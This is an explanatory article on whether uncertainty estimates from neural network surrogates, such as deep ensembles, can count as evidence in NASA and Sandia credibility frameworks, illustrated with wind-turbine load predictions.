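# Neural network uncertainty estimates as evidence of model credibility

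## What is a credibility assessment, and what uncertainty does a neural network report?

Engineers use computer simulations to predict how an aircraft, a spacecraft or a wind turbine will behave in conditions they cannot easily test. When a simulation is too slow for its purpose, they train a surrogate, a neural network that reproduces the simulation's results quickly. For example, a surrogate might predict the bending load on a turbine tower in milliseconds, while the simulation takes a day. The network returns one number, and a reviewer who must decide whether a design can rely on it asks how far off it could be.

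In *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms*, Bellini, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) describe a surrogate model that predicts turbine loads fast enough for real-time control. They trained a network on 25,515 simulations of a single turbine, then added a second stage to correct the loads for conditions inside a farm, where turbines stand in each other's wakes. When they compared the predictions with simulations of a 32-turbine farm, the errors were generally below 15% for the loads studied, including the bending moment at the base of the tower.

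That figure only partly helps the reviewer, because it summarizes how the network did over a set of test cases, and its prediction for today's wind and sea may be better or much worse. The figure also measures the network's error against another simulation rather than a real turbine. NASA (2026), in its handbook on models and simulations, points out that a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it copies and adds some of its own. How much this matters depends on the use. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, notes that aerodynamic surrogates good enough for exploring early designs may still be too unreliable for a loads database or certification.

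### What a credibility assessment rates

A credibility assessment is a structured judgement of the evidence behind a model's results for a stated use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) defines credibility as the quality that elicits belief or trust in those results. NASA first developed the standard in response to a 2004 report and took account of findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The agency particularly needs such a standard because its engineers rely more on models than makers of commercial aircraft do. An aircraft maker can fly a new design for many hours and find out what the models got wrong, but NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it has little chance to test where they will operate.

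Sandia National Laboratories, which does modelling for the US nuclear weapons programme, has its own scheme, known as PCMM. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) sets out six elements, each rated on a graded scale: the fidelity of the geometry, the fidelity of the physics, code verification, solution verification, model validation, and uncertainty quantification together with sensitivity analysis. Its users include the people who run the simulations, the managers who track their progress, funders, and the decision makers who act on the results. A rating describes the state of the evidence, and Oberkampf and colleagues leave it to the project to decide whether the prediction is accurate enough for the job.

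Engineers use two of the words in that list, verification and validation, more strictly than most people do. Verification determines how far a model complies with its specifications, including the mathematics it is supposed to implement. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual shorthand, in which verification means solving the equations correctly and validation means solving the correct equations. To verify a model of the tower load, an engineer would check that the code computes the turbine's motion without programming mistakes and with small numerical error. To validate it, the engineer would measure loads on a real tower and compare them with the model's predictions.

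Uncertainty quantification means identifying what is uncertain in a model and its inputs, and working out how uncertain the results are. Oberkampf and colleagues separate it from validation because validation measures accuracy at the conditions where someone has run an experiment, whereas decisions based on the model usually concern other conditions, for which someone has to estimate the total uncertainty.

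A good uncertainty estimate cannot replace the other elements of a credibility assessment. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024), a Sandia presentation, lists what uncertainty quantification leaves unaddressed: whether the team is solving the right problem, whether the model represents the important physics, whether the code has bugs, and how large the numerical errors are. If the simulation behind the tower surrogate has a bug in its wave forces, a network trained on its output could still produce narrow, steady error bars around the wrong load.

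According to NASA's handbook, machine-learning surrogates that support critical decisions face the same credibility evaluation as other models. But a conventional simulation starts from physics and uses data to set some parameters or check the results, while a learned model, such as a neural network, depends primarily on data. An assessment of a learned model therefore has to begin with the credibility of the data, according to Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*.

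### Where the error comes from

A simulation has four main sources of error. The inputs may be wrong, as when the wind and waves the engineer entered differ slightly from those the turbine meets. The parameters may be wrong, such as the coefficient that sets how strongly the water drags on the floating platform. The numerical solution is only approximate, because the computer divides space and time into finite steps and rounds its arithmetic. Finally, the equations may omit or misrepresent something, so that no choice of parameters would make the model match reality. This is called model-form error. For example, the wind-farm simulator that Bellini and colleagues used has no built-in representation of a wake's vertical deflection, so they had to add a wake model that includes it.

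A surrogate has its own versions of the uncertainties listed above. Its parameters include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the engineer estimates from a finite set of runs. Its form can also be deficient. For example, Bellini and colleagues did not explicitly model wind shear, the change of wind speed with height, and rely on the correction stage to make up for part of its effect. Acquesta describes the same accumulation for networks that correct a simulation's equations from within. The uncertainty in the network's parameters, architecture and numerical behaviour adds to the uncertainty already in the equations.

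Engineers also sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Aleatory uncertainty (spelled "aleatoric" in machine-learning papers) comes from variability in the system itself, such as gusts of wind. Bellini and colleagues simulated each wind condition with five random seeds, which produced five turbulence patterns with the same general character. The turbine responds differently to each pattern, and further study of the turbine would not tell an engineer which gusts will arrive in the next ten minutes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the drag coefficient of a given platform in given conditions, if treated as a fixed quantity, has a true value that nobody knows exactly, and tests on a scale model in a tank would narrow it down. Model-form error is also epistemic.

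Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty call for different remedies. An engineer can reduce epistemic uncertainty by paying for tests or data, but has to deal with gusts, which are aleatory, by strengthening the tower or changing how the turbine operates. The same quantity often involves both kinds of uncertainty. According to NASA's handbook, it takes years of data to get even a rough idea of how wind profiles vary at a single location. An engineer with only a few months of records is therefore uncertain about both the next gust and how gusty the place is. The handbook advises caution before labeling a source aleatory, since a wrong label can produce very misleading results.

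### From a single number to a distribution

After training, an ordinary neural network is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. When it predicts a load, that output is a single number. If the engineer enters a wave height twice as large as any in the training data, the network still returns a single number, and nothing about that number shows that the input was outside the training range.

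A network that sorts inputs into classes seems to offer more. Suppose it reads sensor signals and chooses between "blade intact", "blade cracked" and "sensor fault". Its last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training pushes these values towards the frequencies in the training data, but the formula does not ensure that predictions with a score of 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Softmax turns any three numbers into values that look like probabilities, including the scores for a kind of signal that was absent from the training data. The scores also come from a single set of weights, and a second training run on the same data might have produced different weights and scores. Gillis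 and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a model that is 95% confident in the wrong class gives false assurance that people may not question, whereas high reported uncertainty would let someone step in before a decision is made.

The reviewer needs a trustworthy predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible values of an output, as opposed to a single best guess. For the tower, it might be a bell curve centred on 100 meganewton-metres with a standard deviation of 5, which means the load has a 90% probability of lying between about 92 and 108. Softmax scores already have the form of a predictive distribution, but they don't account for uncertainty about the weights and include no check against actual outcomes.

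Among the many methods that Gillis and Trappenberg review, four are the usual ways of attaching uncertainty to a network:

- A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, that the engineer trains from different random starting weights and whose predictions the engineer then combines.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed value for each, and its prediction is an average over that distribution.
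- With Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer runs one network many times, switches off a random selection of its internal units on each run, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty.
- With post-hoc calibration, the engineer leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its stated confidence, using data kept back from training.

### Checking the probabilities

One can seldom check a probability against a single case. If a model gives a 90% chance that a blade is intact and the blade turns out to have a crack, the 90% may still have been reasonable. With hundreds of such predictions, one can compare the stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Calibration is the agreement between the two. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the predictions to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Engineers use the word differently.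 NASA's standard defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with reference data. Calling that "parameter calibration" helps avoid confusion.

For a quantity such as a load, the natural check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's intervals. Suppose the engineer holds back 200 simulations and computes a 90% interval for each. About 180 of the results should fall inside their intervals. If only 150 do, coverage is 75%, and the intervals are too narrow. The "true" values in this test are simulation results, so even perfect coverage would not show how accurately the simulation represents the real tower.

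Much of the evidence about the four methods comes from classifiers, often of images, and there the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving each group a weight in proportion to its size. With $N$ predictions in all and $n_b$ in group $b$,

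$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 200 predictions. It makes 100 of them with a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of those are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It makes the other 100 with a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are correct, so there is no gap. Each group holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Neither group has a gap of 0.05, because the ECE averages the two. All of the error comes from the more confident predictions, which a user is least likely to double-check.

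Calibration and coverage are also relative to a particular set of data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is applied to. Bellini and colleagues tested a mild shift by replacing 2-metre waves with 3-metre waves that had a longer period and came from a slightly different direction, a combination absent from the training data. They report that generalising across environmental and control conditions remains a challenge, especially for large farms.

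A credibility assessor would also ask about a second boundary, that of the validation domain, the range of conditions in which someone has compared a model's results with measurements. The two boundaries can differ. For example, an engineer can simulate a storm that nobody has measured and train the surrogate on it. A prediction for that storm involves no distribution shift but lies outside the validation domain.

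The engineer can use a deep ensemble, a Bayesian neural network, Monte Carlo dropout or post-hoc calibration to give the reviewer an interval along with the predicted load. The reviewer then has to decide whether that interval can count, in a credibility assessment, as evidence of how far the prediction may lie from the real load.

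## What do maturity frameworks require of an uncertainty estimate?

Engineers call graded schemes such as PCMM and NASA-STD-7009B credibility frameworks or maturity frameworks. An assessor compares a team's evidence with the written description of each level and picks the level that fits. Both schemes have a scale for uncertainty, and the rating depends on how the team arrived at its interval, including which uncertainties it looked for and how it combined them. A predicted load of 92 to 108 meganewton-metres does not get a higher rating than one of 80 to 120 just because the interval is narrower.

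Oberkampf and colleagues report that people often misread a rise in a PCMM score as a sign that the predictions have become more accurate. Suppose a team at level 0 for uncertainty starts running multiple simulations and finds that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect. Its score rises to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows how much weld strength could change the result.

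### Sandia's scale

PCMM's uncertainty element also covers sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that most affect a result or its uncertainty. The levels run from 0 to 3 and are cumulative, so a team at level 2 must also have met all level 1 requirements.

At level 0, the team relies on judgement. It runs the model with one best value for each input and gets one load. It may try a few what-if cases, such as waves a metre higher, but it does not address uncertainty systematically.

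At level 1 the team identifies the uncertainties and propagates them through the model to see how they affect the result. For the tower, the team might draw several hundred combinations of wave height, gust pattern and drag coefficient, run the model on each, and look at the spread of the loads. The team may lump all the uncertainties together and make strong assumptions, such as that every input follows a bell curve or that the inputs vary independently. But strong winds and high waves tend to occur together, so a team that treats them as independent will underestimate how often the tower faces both at once.

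At level 2 the team separates aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in both the inputs and the results. Suppose it wants to know the chance that the load exceeds 110 meganewton-metres in a certain storm, and the drag coefficient could have either of two values. Gusts push the load over the limit in 1% of runs with the lower value and in 7% with the higher value. A level 2 analysis reports a chance of 1% or 7%, depending on the drag coefficient. A level 1 analysis might give the two values equal weight and report 4%, which hides the fact that a wave tank test could show which drag coefficient is correct.

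Level 2 also requires a quantitative sensitivity analysis for most parameters and an estimate of the numerical error that the propagation introduces. Some strong assumptions may remain if there is reason to think they matter little. Colleagues must have reviewed the work to some extent. This review can be informal or internal under the element's definition, although the executive summary of the same document mentions external reviewers at level 2.

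At level 3 the team treats both kinds of uncertainty comprehensively and makes no significant assumptions. It shows that the numerical errors from propagation are small. It also extends the sensitivity analysis to the form of the model. For a wind farm, the team could swap in a different wake model and see how much the predicted tower load changes. If the application lies outside the conditions the team has tested the model in, the team investigates how much uncertainty the extrapolation adds. Independent reviewers, such as the customer or people outside the organisation, examine the work.

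Oberkampf and colleagues attach a typical use to each level:

| PCMM level | Consequence of the decision | Role of the simulation | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Minimal | Scoping studies |
| 1 | Moderate | Some | Preliminary design |
| 2 | High | High | Final design, support for qualification |
| 3 | High | The decision rests mainly on the simulation | Certification |

A team that uses the tower surrogate to compare early platform concepts might therefore accept level 0 or 1. It would need level 3 to certify the tower based mainly on simulations, with few tests of the complete system.

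These pairings are guidance. Oberkampf and colleagues decided against basing the scale on risk because assessing the risk of a complex system is difficult and expensive, and decision makers differ widely in how much risk they will accept. They also kept the rating separate from any project's requirements, though a project can set a required level for each element and compare it with the assessed level afterwards.

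Teams often meet only some of the conditions of a level, in which case PCMM allows fractional scores. A team that has met all of level 1 and half of level 2 might receive 1.5.

Verification also limits the uncertainty score. PCMM has two elements for it. Code verification covers whether the software implements its equations correctly, and solution verification covers the numerical error in particular results and human mistakes in producing them. If $C$ and $S$ are the scores for these two elements, the score $U$ for uncertainty must satisfy

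$$U \le \min(C, S) + 2$$

With a 1 for code verification and a 0 for solution verification, a team cannot score above 2 for uncertainty, however good its analysis.

A surrogate can also score poorly on the physics fidelity element, where a fully empirical model, one built entirely from statistical fits to data, receives level 0. Oberkampf and colleagues had fits to experiments in mind, but an assessor could reasonably put a plain network trained on simulation results in the same class. The tower surrogate could then score 2 for uncertainty and 0 for physics. Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against averaging such scores, and compare doing so to computing the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links.

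### NASA's scale

NASA's standard has a factor called uncertainty characterization, with levels from 0 to 4.

- **Level 0:** The evidence is insufficient.
- **Level 1:** The team has identified sources of uncertainty in the inputs and described them in words, for example as small or large. It has not worked out their effect on the results.
- **Level 2:** The team has identified most sources, expressed them in numbers and classified them correctly, using expert opinion or experimental data. It has addressed their effect on the results by a shortcut, such as running only the extreme values of each input or varying only the inputs that matter most.
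- **Level 3:** The team reports quantitative uncertainties for most outputs after propagating all known sources. It uses a comprehensive method such as Monte Carlo sampling, in which it draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times over. (This is not the same as Monte Carlo dropout.)
- **Level 4:** The team performs a statistical analysis of the uncertainty in every output, after a rigorous and validated propagation of all known sources.

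NASA requires a team to meet every condition of a level before claiming it. If a team has quantified the uncertainty in wind, waves and drag and classified each one correctly, but has not carried any of them through to the tower load, it stays at level 1. An assessor using PCMM could record the partial progress in a fractional score.

NASA's wording leaves unclear whether levels 3 and 4 for uncertainty characterization require correct classification of the sources. The condition appears at level 2, and the definitions of the higher levels do not repeat it. For some other factors, including process management, NASA states that a higher level requires the conditions of a lower one, but it does not say this for uncertainty characterization. The sensible reading is that a team at level 3 should still have classified its sources, since it can hardly propagate uncertainties properly without knowing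 what kind they are, although the text gives some support for skipping the step.

NASA refers to "known" sources of uncertainty, and a team can propagate all of those and still miss an important one. PCMM refers to all plausible sources, which gives a reviewer more grounds to object. NASA partly makes up for this by recommending that teams record any significant physical processes, scenarios or environments they left out of the uncertainty analysis.

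PCMM includes sensitivity analysis and peer review in its uncertainty element, whereas NASA rates each under a separate factor. At the top level for technical review, independent reviewers must assess the uncertainty work against the level definitions, and they or their agents must reproduce its outcomes. For a neural network, that would presumably mean giving reviewers the training data and code as well as the finished model.

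NASA uses the consequence of a decision mainly to determine how closely a project should follow the standard. Its matrix combines that consequence, from negligible to catastrophic, with the model's influence, from negligible to controlling, where controlling means that decision makers have no other information. A project is a clear candidate for following the standard in full if the model is controlling and the consequence is at least moderate, or if the model has only moderate influence but the consequence could be catastrophic. Criticality should also inform the minimum level for each factor, but the project sets those minimums itself.

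Under ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models of medical devices, teams match the rigour of their evidence to the risk of relying on the model. The standard has no fixed levels. According to NASA's handbook, ASME V&V 40 adapts several concepts from the NASA standard.

At every level, NASA's standard requires an analyst who reports a result to give the decision maker a quantitative estimate of its uncertainty, a qualitative description of it, or a clear statement that neither is available. The analyst must also describe the process that produced the estimate, so a team that reports an interval from a neural network would have to explain how it obtained the interval.

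### Five requirements

The two scales have different numbers of levels and draw the lines in different places, but they have a common core. A team that wants a high rating for the uncertainty in its results has to do five things:

1. **Identify the sources.** For the tower surrogate, these include the wind and waves, the drag coefficient, the numerical error and omissions of the original simulation, and the network's own weights.
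2. **Quantify them.** Each source needs a range or a probability distribution, since a word such as "small" could mean different things to different readers.
3. **Classify them.** The team decides which sources are aleatory, which are epistemic, and which are a mixture.
4. **Propagate them to the outputs.** The reviewer cares about uncertainty in the wave height only because it makes the load uncertain.
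5. **Show that the propagation is sound.** The team needs enough runs and defensible assumptions. If it runs 100 gust patterns and one of them exceeds the limit, its estimate of a 1% chance rests on a single run.

The requirements enter the two scales at different levels:

| Requirement | PCMM | NASA-STD-7009B |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Level 1 | Level 1 for inputs, level 2 for most sources |
| Quantify | Level 1 | Level 2 |
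| Classify | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Propagate | Level 1 | Level 2 by a shortcut, level 3 for all known sources |
| Show soundness | Level 2 for an estimate of the numerical error, level 3 for proof that it is small and for the absence of significant assumptions | Level 4 |

None of the five requirements specifies a technique. According to a Sandia presentation by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, an assessor using PCMM asks whether the team's work meets the requirement, regardless of the method used. Deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and post-hoc calibration are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable in themselves.

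This freedom means the team has to explain what its estimate covers. If a network returns a load of 100 with an interval of 92 to 108, the uncertainty is quantified and attached to the output, but the assessor still has to know which sources it includes. The same interval could reflect only the gusts or only the choice of starting weights. The third requirement may be the hardest to meet, because researchers disagree about whether networks can separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all.

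### Use outside the validation domain

Suppose the team has met all five requirements for the tower surrogate, and someone then uses it for a storm worse than any on record. NASA rates this use under another factor, the use assessment, which compares the proposed use with the uses the model is suited to.

Level 4 on this factor requires the proposed use to lie within the validation domain and be nearly identical to earlier uses of the model. Level 3 requires it to lie within the verification domain, where the team has shown that the model's solutions are correct, and allows minor differences from earlier uses. Level 2 allows moderate differences, as long as the model stays within the limits in which it functions. The rating cannot exceed level 1 if the use differs substantially from earlier ones or if nobody has used the model before. This limit applies to a new surrogate even if its uncertainty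 estimate would be rated level 4.

The rating comes with a rule that an analyst must either stay within the permissible uses and the domains of verification and validation or attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which type of limit the analyst exceeded, by how much, and how this may have affected the results. If the team has compared predicted loads with measurements in waves of up to 6 metres and then predicts the load in waves of 10 metres, the warning would state that the waves were 4 metres above the validated range and assess the likely effect on the load.

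This warning is still needed when the interval is wide. The network's interval might grow from 16 to 40 meganewton-metres as the waves get higher. That might help the analyst assess the effect of leaving the validated range, but only if there is independent reason to believe that the interval grows by the right amount. The analyst has no measurements outside the validated range to check this.

The team also can't easily enlarge the validation domain by running more simulations. NASA allows it to validate a surrogate against a more detailed simulation, but that simulation must meet the conditions of the level the team claims. For level 3 on the validation factor, the detailed simulation would have to agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, or with a still better simulation that does. A surrogate therefore gets no credit at level 3 for matching an unvalidated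 simulation in 10-metre waves, even if the match is perfect.

PCMM addresses extrapolation within its elements and has no equivalent of the warning. Level 3 for uncertainty requires the team to have studied the uncertainty that extrapolation introduces. Level 3 for physics fidelity requires the extrapolation to follow well-understood physical principles, which an ordinary neural network does not provide.

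### Applying the frameworks to learned models

Sandia designed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) for simulations that solve equations. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues) describes it as a tool that Sandia uses to elicit expert judgement, mainly about physics-based simulations. Experts who rate a neural network have less experience to draw on, and some of the level descriptions do not fit such a model.

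Acquesta has proposed a set of elements for machine learning to deal with this. Data representation replaces geometry. Domain knowledge replaces physics fidelity, since engineers also use machine learning for problems where physical laws are not the only constraints a model should satisfy. The proposal combines code and solution verification into one element, which Acquesta considers one of the hardest to define because a learned model does not start from equations. It also adds an element for explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

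Validation and uncertainty quantification remain after the change, and Acquesta calls them readily transferable because both are already core areas of research on the credibility of machine learning. This is encouraging for using a network's uncertainty estimate as evidence, but Acquesta is judging the state of research and does not rate any actual estimate. Acquesta also mentions many outstanding challenges, and the presentation shows the 2007 uncertainty levels unchanged, without a version for networks.

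Sandia has gone further with explainability, for which Goode and colleagues have drafted levels from 0 to 3. At the top level, a team that uses a black-box model must justify rigorously why a more complex model is better than one that people can interpret, and external reviewers must examine its explanations. Goode and colleagues say the levels are still in development and that there are no agreed standards for explainability. If Sandia adopts the draft, a team with an excellent uncertainty estimate could still fall short because it cannot explain what its network does.

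NASA instead applies its existing factors to learned models as well. Its handbook, approved in February 2026, has a section on artificial intelligence that mostly concerns data. A team should, where applicable, show that its training data cover both normal and off-nominal conditions, that it has looked for coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the model will fail on noisy inputs. The team should also show that the network is complex enough to capture the probability distribution of the real system's responses, but not so complex that it learns accidental patterns.

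The section names no method for estimating a network's uncertainty. It suggests that a team show it has enough data to fit every parameter of the model to the confidence the application needs. This advice suits a simulation with ten coefficients, but a neural network commonly has more weights than training examples, and very different sets of weights can give almost the same predictions. A reviewer may therefore learn little about uncertainty in the load from uncertainty about an individual weight.

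NASA lets projects tailor the standard with approval. The handbook's example is a static, deterministic model, for which a project might justifiably drop the requirements on uncertainty characterization. An ordinary trained network is also deterministic, so a project could use the example as an excuse to drop them too, but only by ignoring the handbook's later warning that deterministic analyses leave uncertainties unaddressed and give incomplete or misleading results.

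The most specific guidance on what a team should include comes from *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, in which Jakeman and colleagues propose 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems. To the four sources of error that affect any simulation, they add two that arise from training:

- **Sampling error** arises because the network learns from a finite and possibly noisy set of examples. If Bellini and colleagues had run a different set of simulations, they would have obtained a slightly different surrogate.
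- **Optimisation error** arises because training can settle on weights that are better than all nearby alternatives but not the best overall. Fitting a polynomial to data has practically no optimisation error, because a computer can find the best coefficients directly. Training a network offers no such guarantee, and the result depends partly on the random starting weights.

Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining the model on different sets of data, and again with different random seeds and starting points, and reporting how much the error varies. They also recommend repeating these tests on benchmark problems that resemble the real application. They observe that teams currently tend to check a trained model only against held-out test data, which does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. If a PCMM assessor gives such a check a 0 for solution verification,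 the uncertainty score cannot rise above 2.

Jakeman and colleagues also argue that quantifying a single source of error is typically not enough. Their examples are Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits a function to data and computes error bars, and variational autoencoders, a type of network that generates new data similar to its training data. They do not mention deep ensembles, but the objection applies to any method whose interval reflects only part of the uncertainty. They want the team to describe all the sources with probability distributions, update those distributions with observations of the real system, and propagate them together to the prediction.

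Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not work well for model-form error, which is hard to express as a distribution over parameters. Validation can assess this error only partly, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions of use. There has been some progress with hybrid models, which embed a less reliable component in reliable equations. For purely learned models, Jakeman and colleagues think reliable methods still require significant research.

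Model-form error is a known source of uncertainty, so a strict assessor could deny level 3 on NASA's scale to a team that leaves it out of the propagation, whichever of the four methods the team uses for the network. The same objection applies to many conventional simulations, because their developers also struggle to quantify what their equations omit. But those developers can at least argue about which terms are missing from the equations. The developer of a surrogate has to make that argument for the original simulation and also find another way to make it for the network.

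## What does disagreement within a deep ensemble measure?

Deep ensembles have the best reputation of the four methods, and Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. Networks that start from different random weights disagree more about some inputs than about others. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using this disagreement as part of an uncertainty estimate.

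### How an ensemble produces an interval

Each network in the ensemble has two outputs instead of one: a mean $\mu(x)$, which is its best guess for input $x$, and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. For every training example with true value $y$, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

Too small a variance makes the second term large whenever the prediction misses, and too large a variance makes the first term larger than it needs to be, so the best value is the typical squared error at inputs like $x$. Suppose the inputs to the tower surrogate describe the average wind and waves but not the individual gusts. Simulations with identical inputs then give different loads, and the variance output can learn how much they differ.

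The rest of the procedure takes four steps:

1. Create several copies of the network, five by default, with different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, collect the mean and the variance from every copy.
4. Average the resulting bell curves with equal weight (a mixture), and replace the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance.

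With $M$ members, the mean and variance of the mixture are

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The ensemble's total variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. People usually interpret the first term as aleatory uncertainty and the second, which is the disagreement between members, as epistemic uncertainty.

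For example, suppose five networks predict the bending load at the root of a turbine blade as 10.0, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2 and 9.6 meganewton-metres, each with a variance of 0.25. The mean is 10.0. The predictions differ from it by 0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, and the average squared difference is 0.08. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.57 and a 90% interval from about 9.1 to 10.9.

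Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on ten standard regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant. They scored each method by the probability it gave to the true values. Five-network ensembles scored better than published results for Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten problems and about the same on the other two, though the ensembles' best guesses were sometimes slightly less accurate. The learned variance matters a good deal to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In a small test with 20 training points, they found that the spread of five ordinary single-output networks was a worse estimate of uncertainty than a learned variance.

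On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ensemble of five networks achieved almost 90% of the improvement in probability score that ten networks achieved over one. But five is a small sample for estimating a spread. If predictions from different seeds follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated from five of them. A team that wants to use the disagreement as evidence should probably train more than five networks.

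### Errors that all the members share

Suppose the true load on the blade is 12. It lies 3.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and under the ensemble's bell curve an error that large has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The five networks' predictions are all too low by roughly the same amount, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the error.

A little algebra makes clear what the disagreement does measure. For any true value $y$,

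$$(\mu_*-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The last term, the disagreement, is the amount by which averaging the members' predictions reduces the squared error. In the example, the members' average squared error is 4.08 and the ensemble's squared error is 4.00. The difference of 0.08 would be the same for any other true value. Averaging does not remove an error common to all the members, so the disagreement does not measure it.

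Disagreement can only come from something that differs between the members. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a 2021 paper, splits epistemic uncertainty into procedural variability, from the randomness of training, and data variability, from the choice of training set. A standard deep ensemble samples only procedural variability. For a surrogate, that leaves several sources out:

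| Source | Varies between members? | How a team could vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, order of the data | Yes | Already varied |
| Choice of training simulations | No | Resample the simulations for each member |
| Design of the network | No | Use several designs |
| Inputs in use, such as a measured wave height | No | Run the ensemble on many plausible inputs |
| Errors in the simulation | No | Train on several simulators |

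Some errors that the networks share do widen the interval, but they are counted as noise instead of disagreement. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a network's variance output learns the noise plus the squared error of its own mean. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial problem in which the curve is hard to learn on the left, where there is almost no noise, and easy on the right, where there is a lot. On the left the networks made a systematic error because of regularisation, which keeps a network from following its training data too closely. The variance outputs there rose well above the true noise, while the disagreement stayed low. An engineer who read the variance outputs as noise would conclude that the system was noisy and that more data would not help, when the networks in fact needed more data.

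If the training simulations had given loads around 12 for this input, the variance outputs should have grown to about 4 rather than stayed at 0.25. So the training data probably could not have revealed the error. For example, the simulation may have the wrong drag coefficient, or the input may lie outside the training range. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can give a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because it has no access to the truth from which the members deviate.

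### Is the disagreement epistemic uncertainty?

Even setting shared errors aside, the spread between seeds may not be the right size. If the engineer repeatedly trained new ensembles of five for the blade, their average predictions would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.13, the square root of 0.08/5, because averaging removes most of the randomness that causes the disagreement. For the disagreement to count as uncertainty about the averaged prediction, it has to stand in for something other than this randomness, and researchers don't agree on what that is.

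Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a frequentist account, which asks how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the data collection and the training. They use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that imitates new data sets by reweighting the one at hand. They made several reweighted versions of each data set, trained an ensemble on every version, and split the total disagreement into a part due to seeds and a part due to the data. They did this for four classification problems:

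| Problem | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Standard ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The seed part was larger in every case, and a standard ensemble captured most of it. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the dominant part of a sound estimate. A rough calculation from these ratios puts a standard ensemble's estimate at 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate. The share is lowest for the skin lesions, which had the least data.

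Those percentages are useful, but the theory behind them gives them limited support. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the correct Bayesian value as the data grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly, that only one setting of the weights does so, and that training finds the best fit. Under those assumptions, every seed would lead to the same network, and the seed part would be zero. The proof therefore supports the data part, which a standard ensemble leaves out. Jain and Bates say the assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks. Assuming that the network can represent the truth also excludes model-form error.

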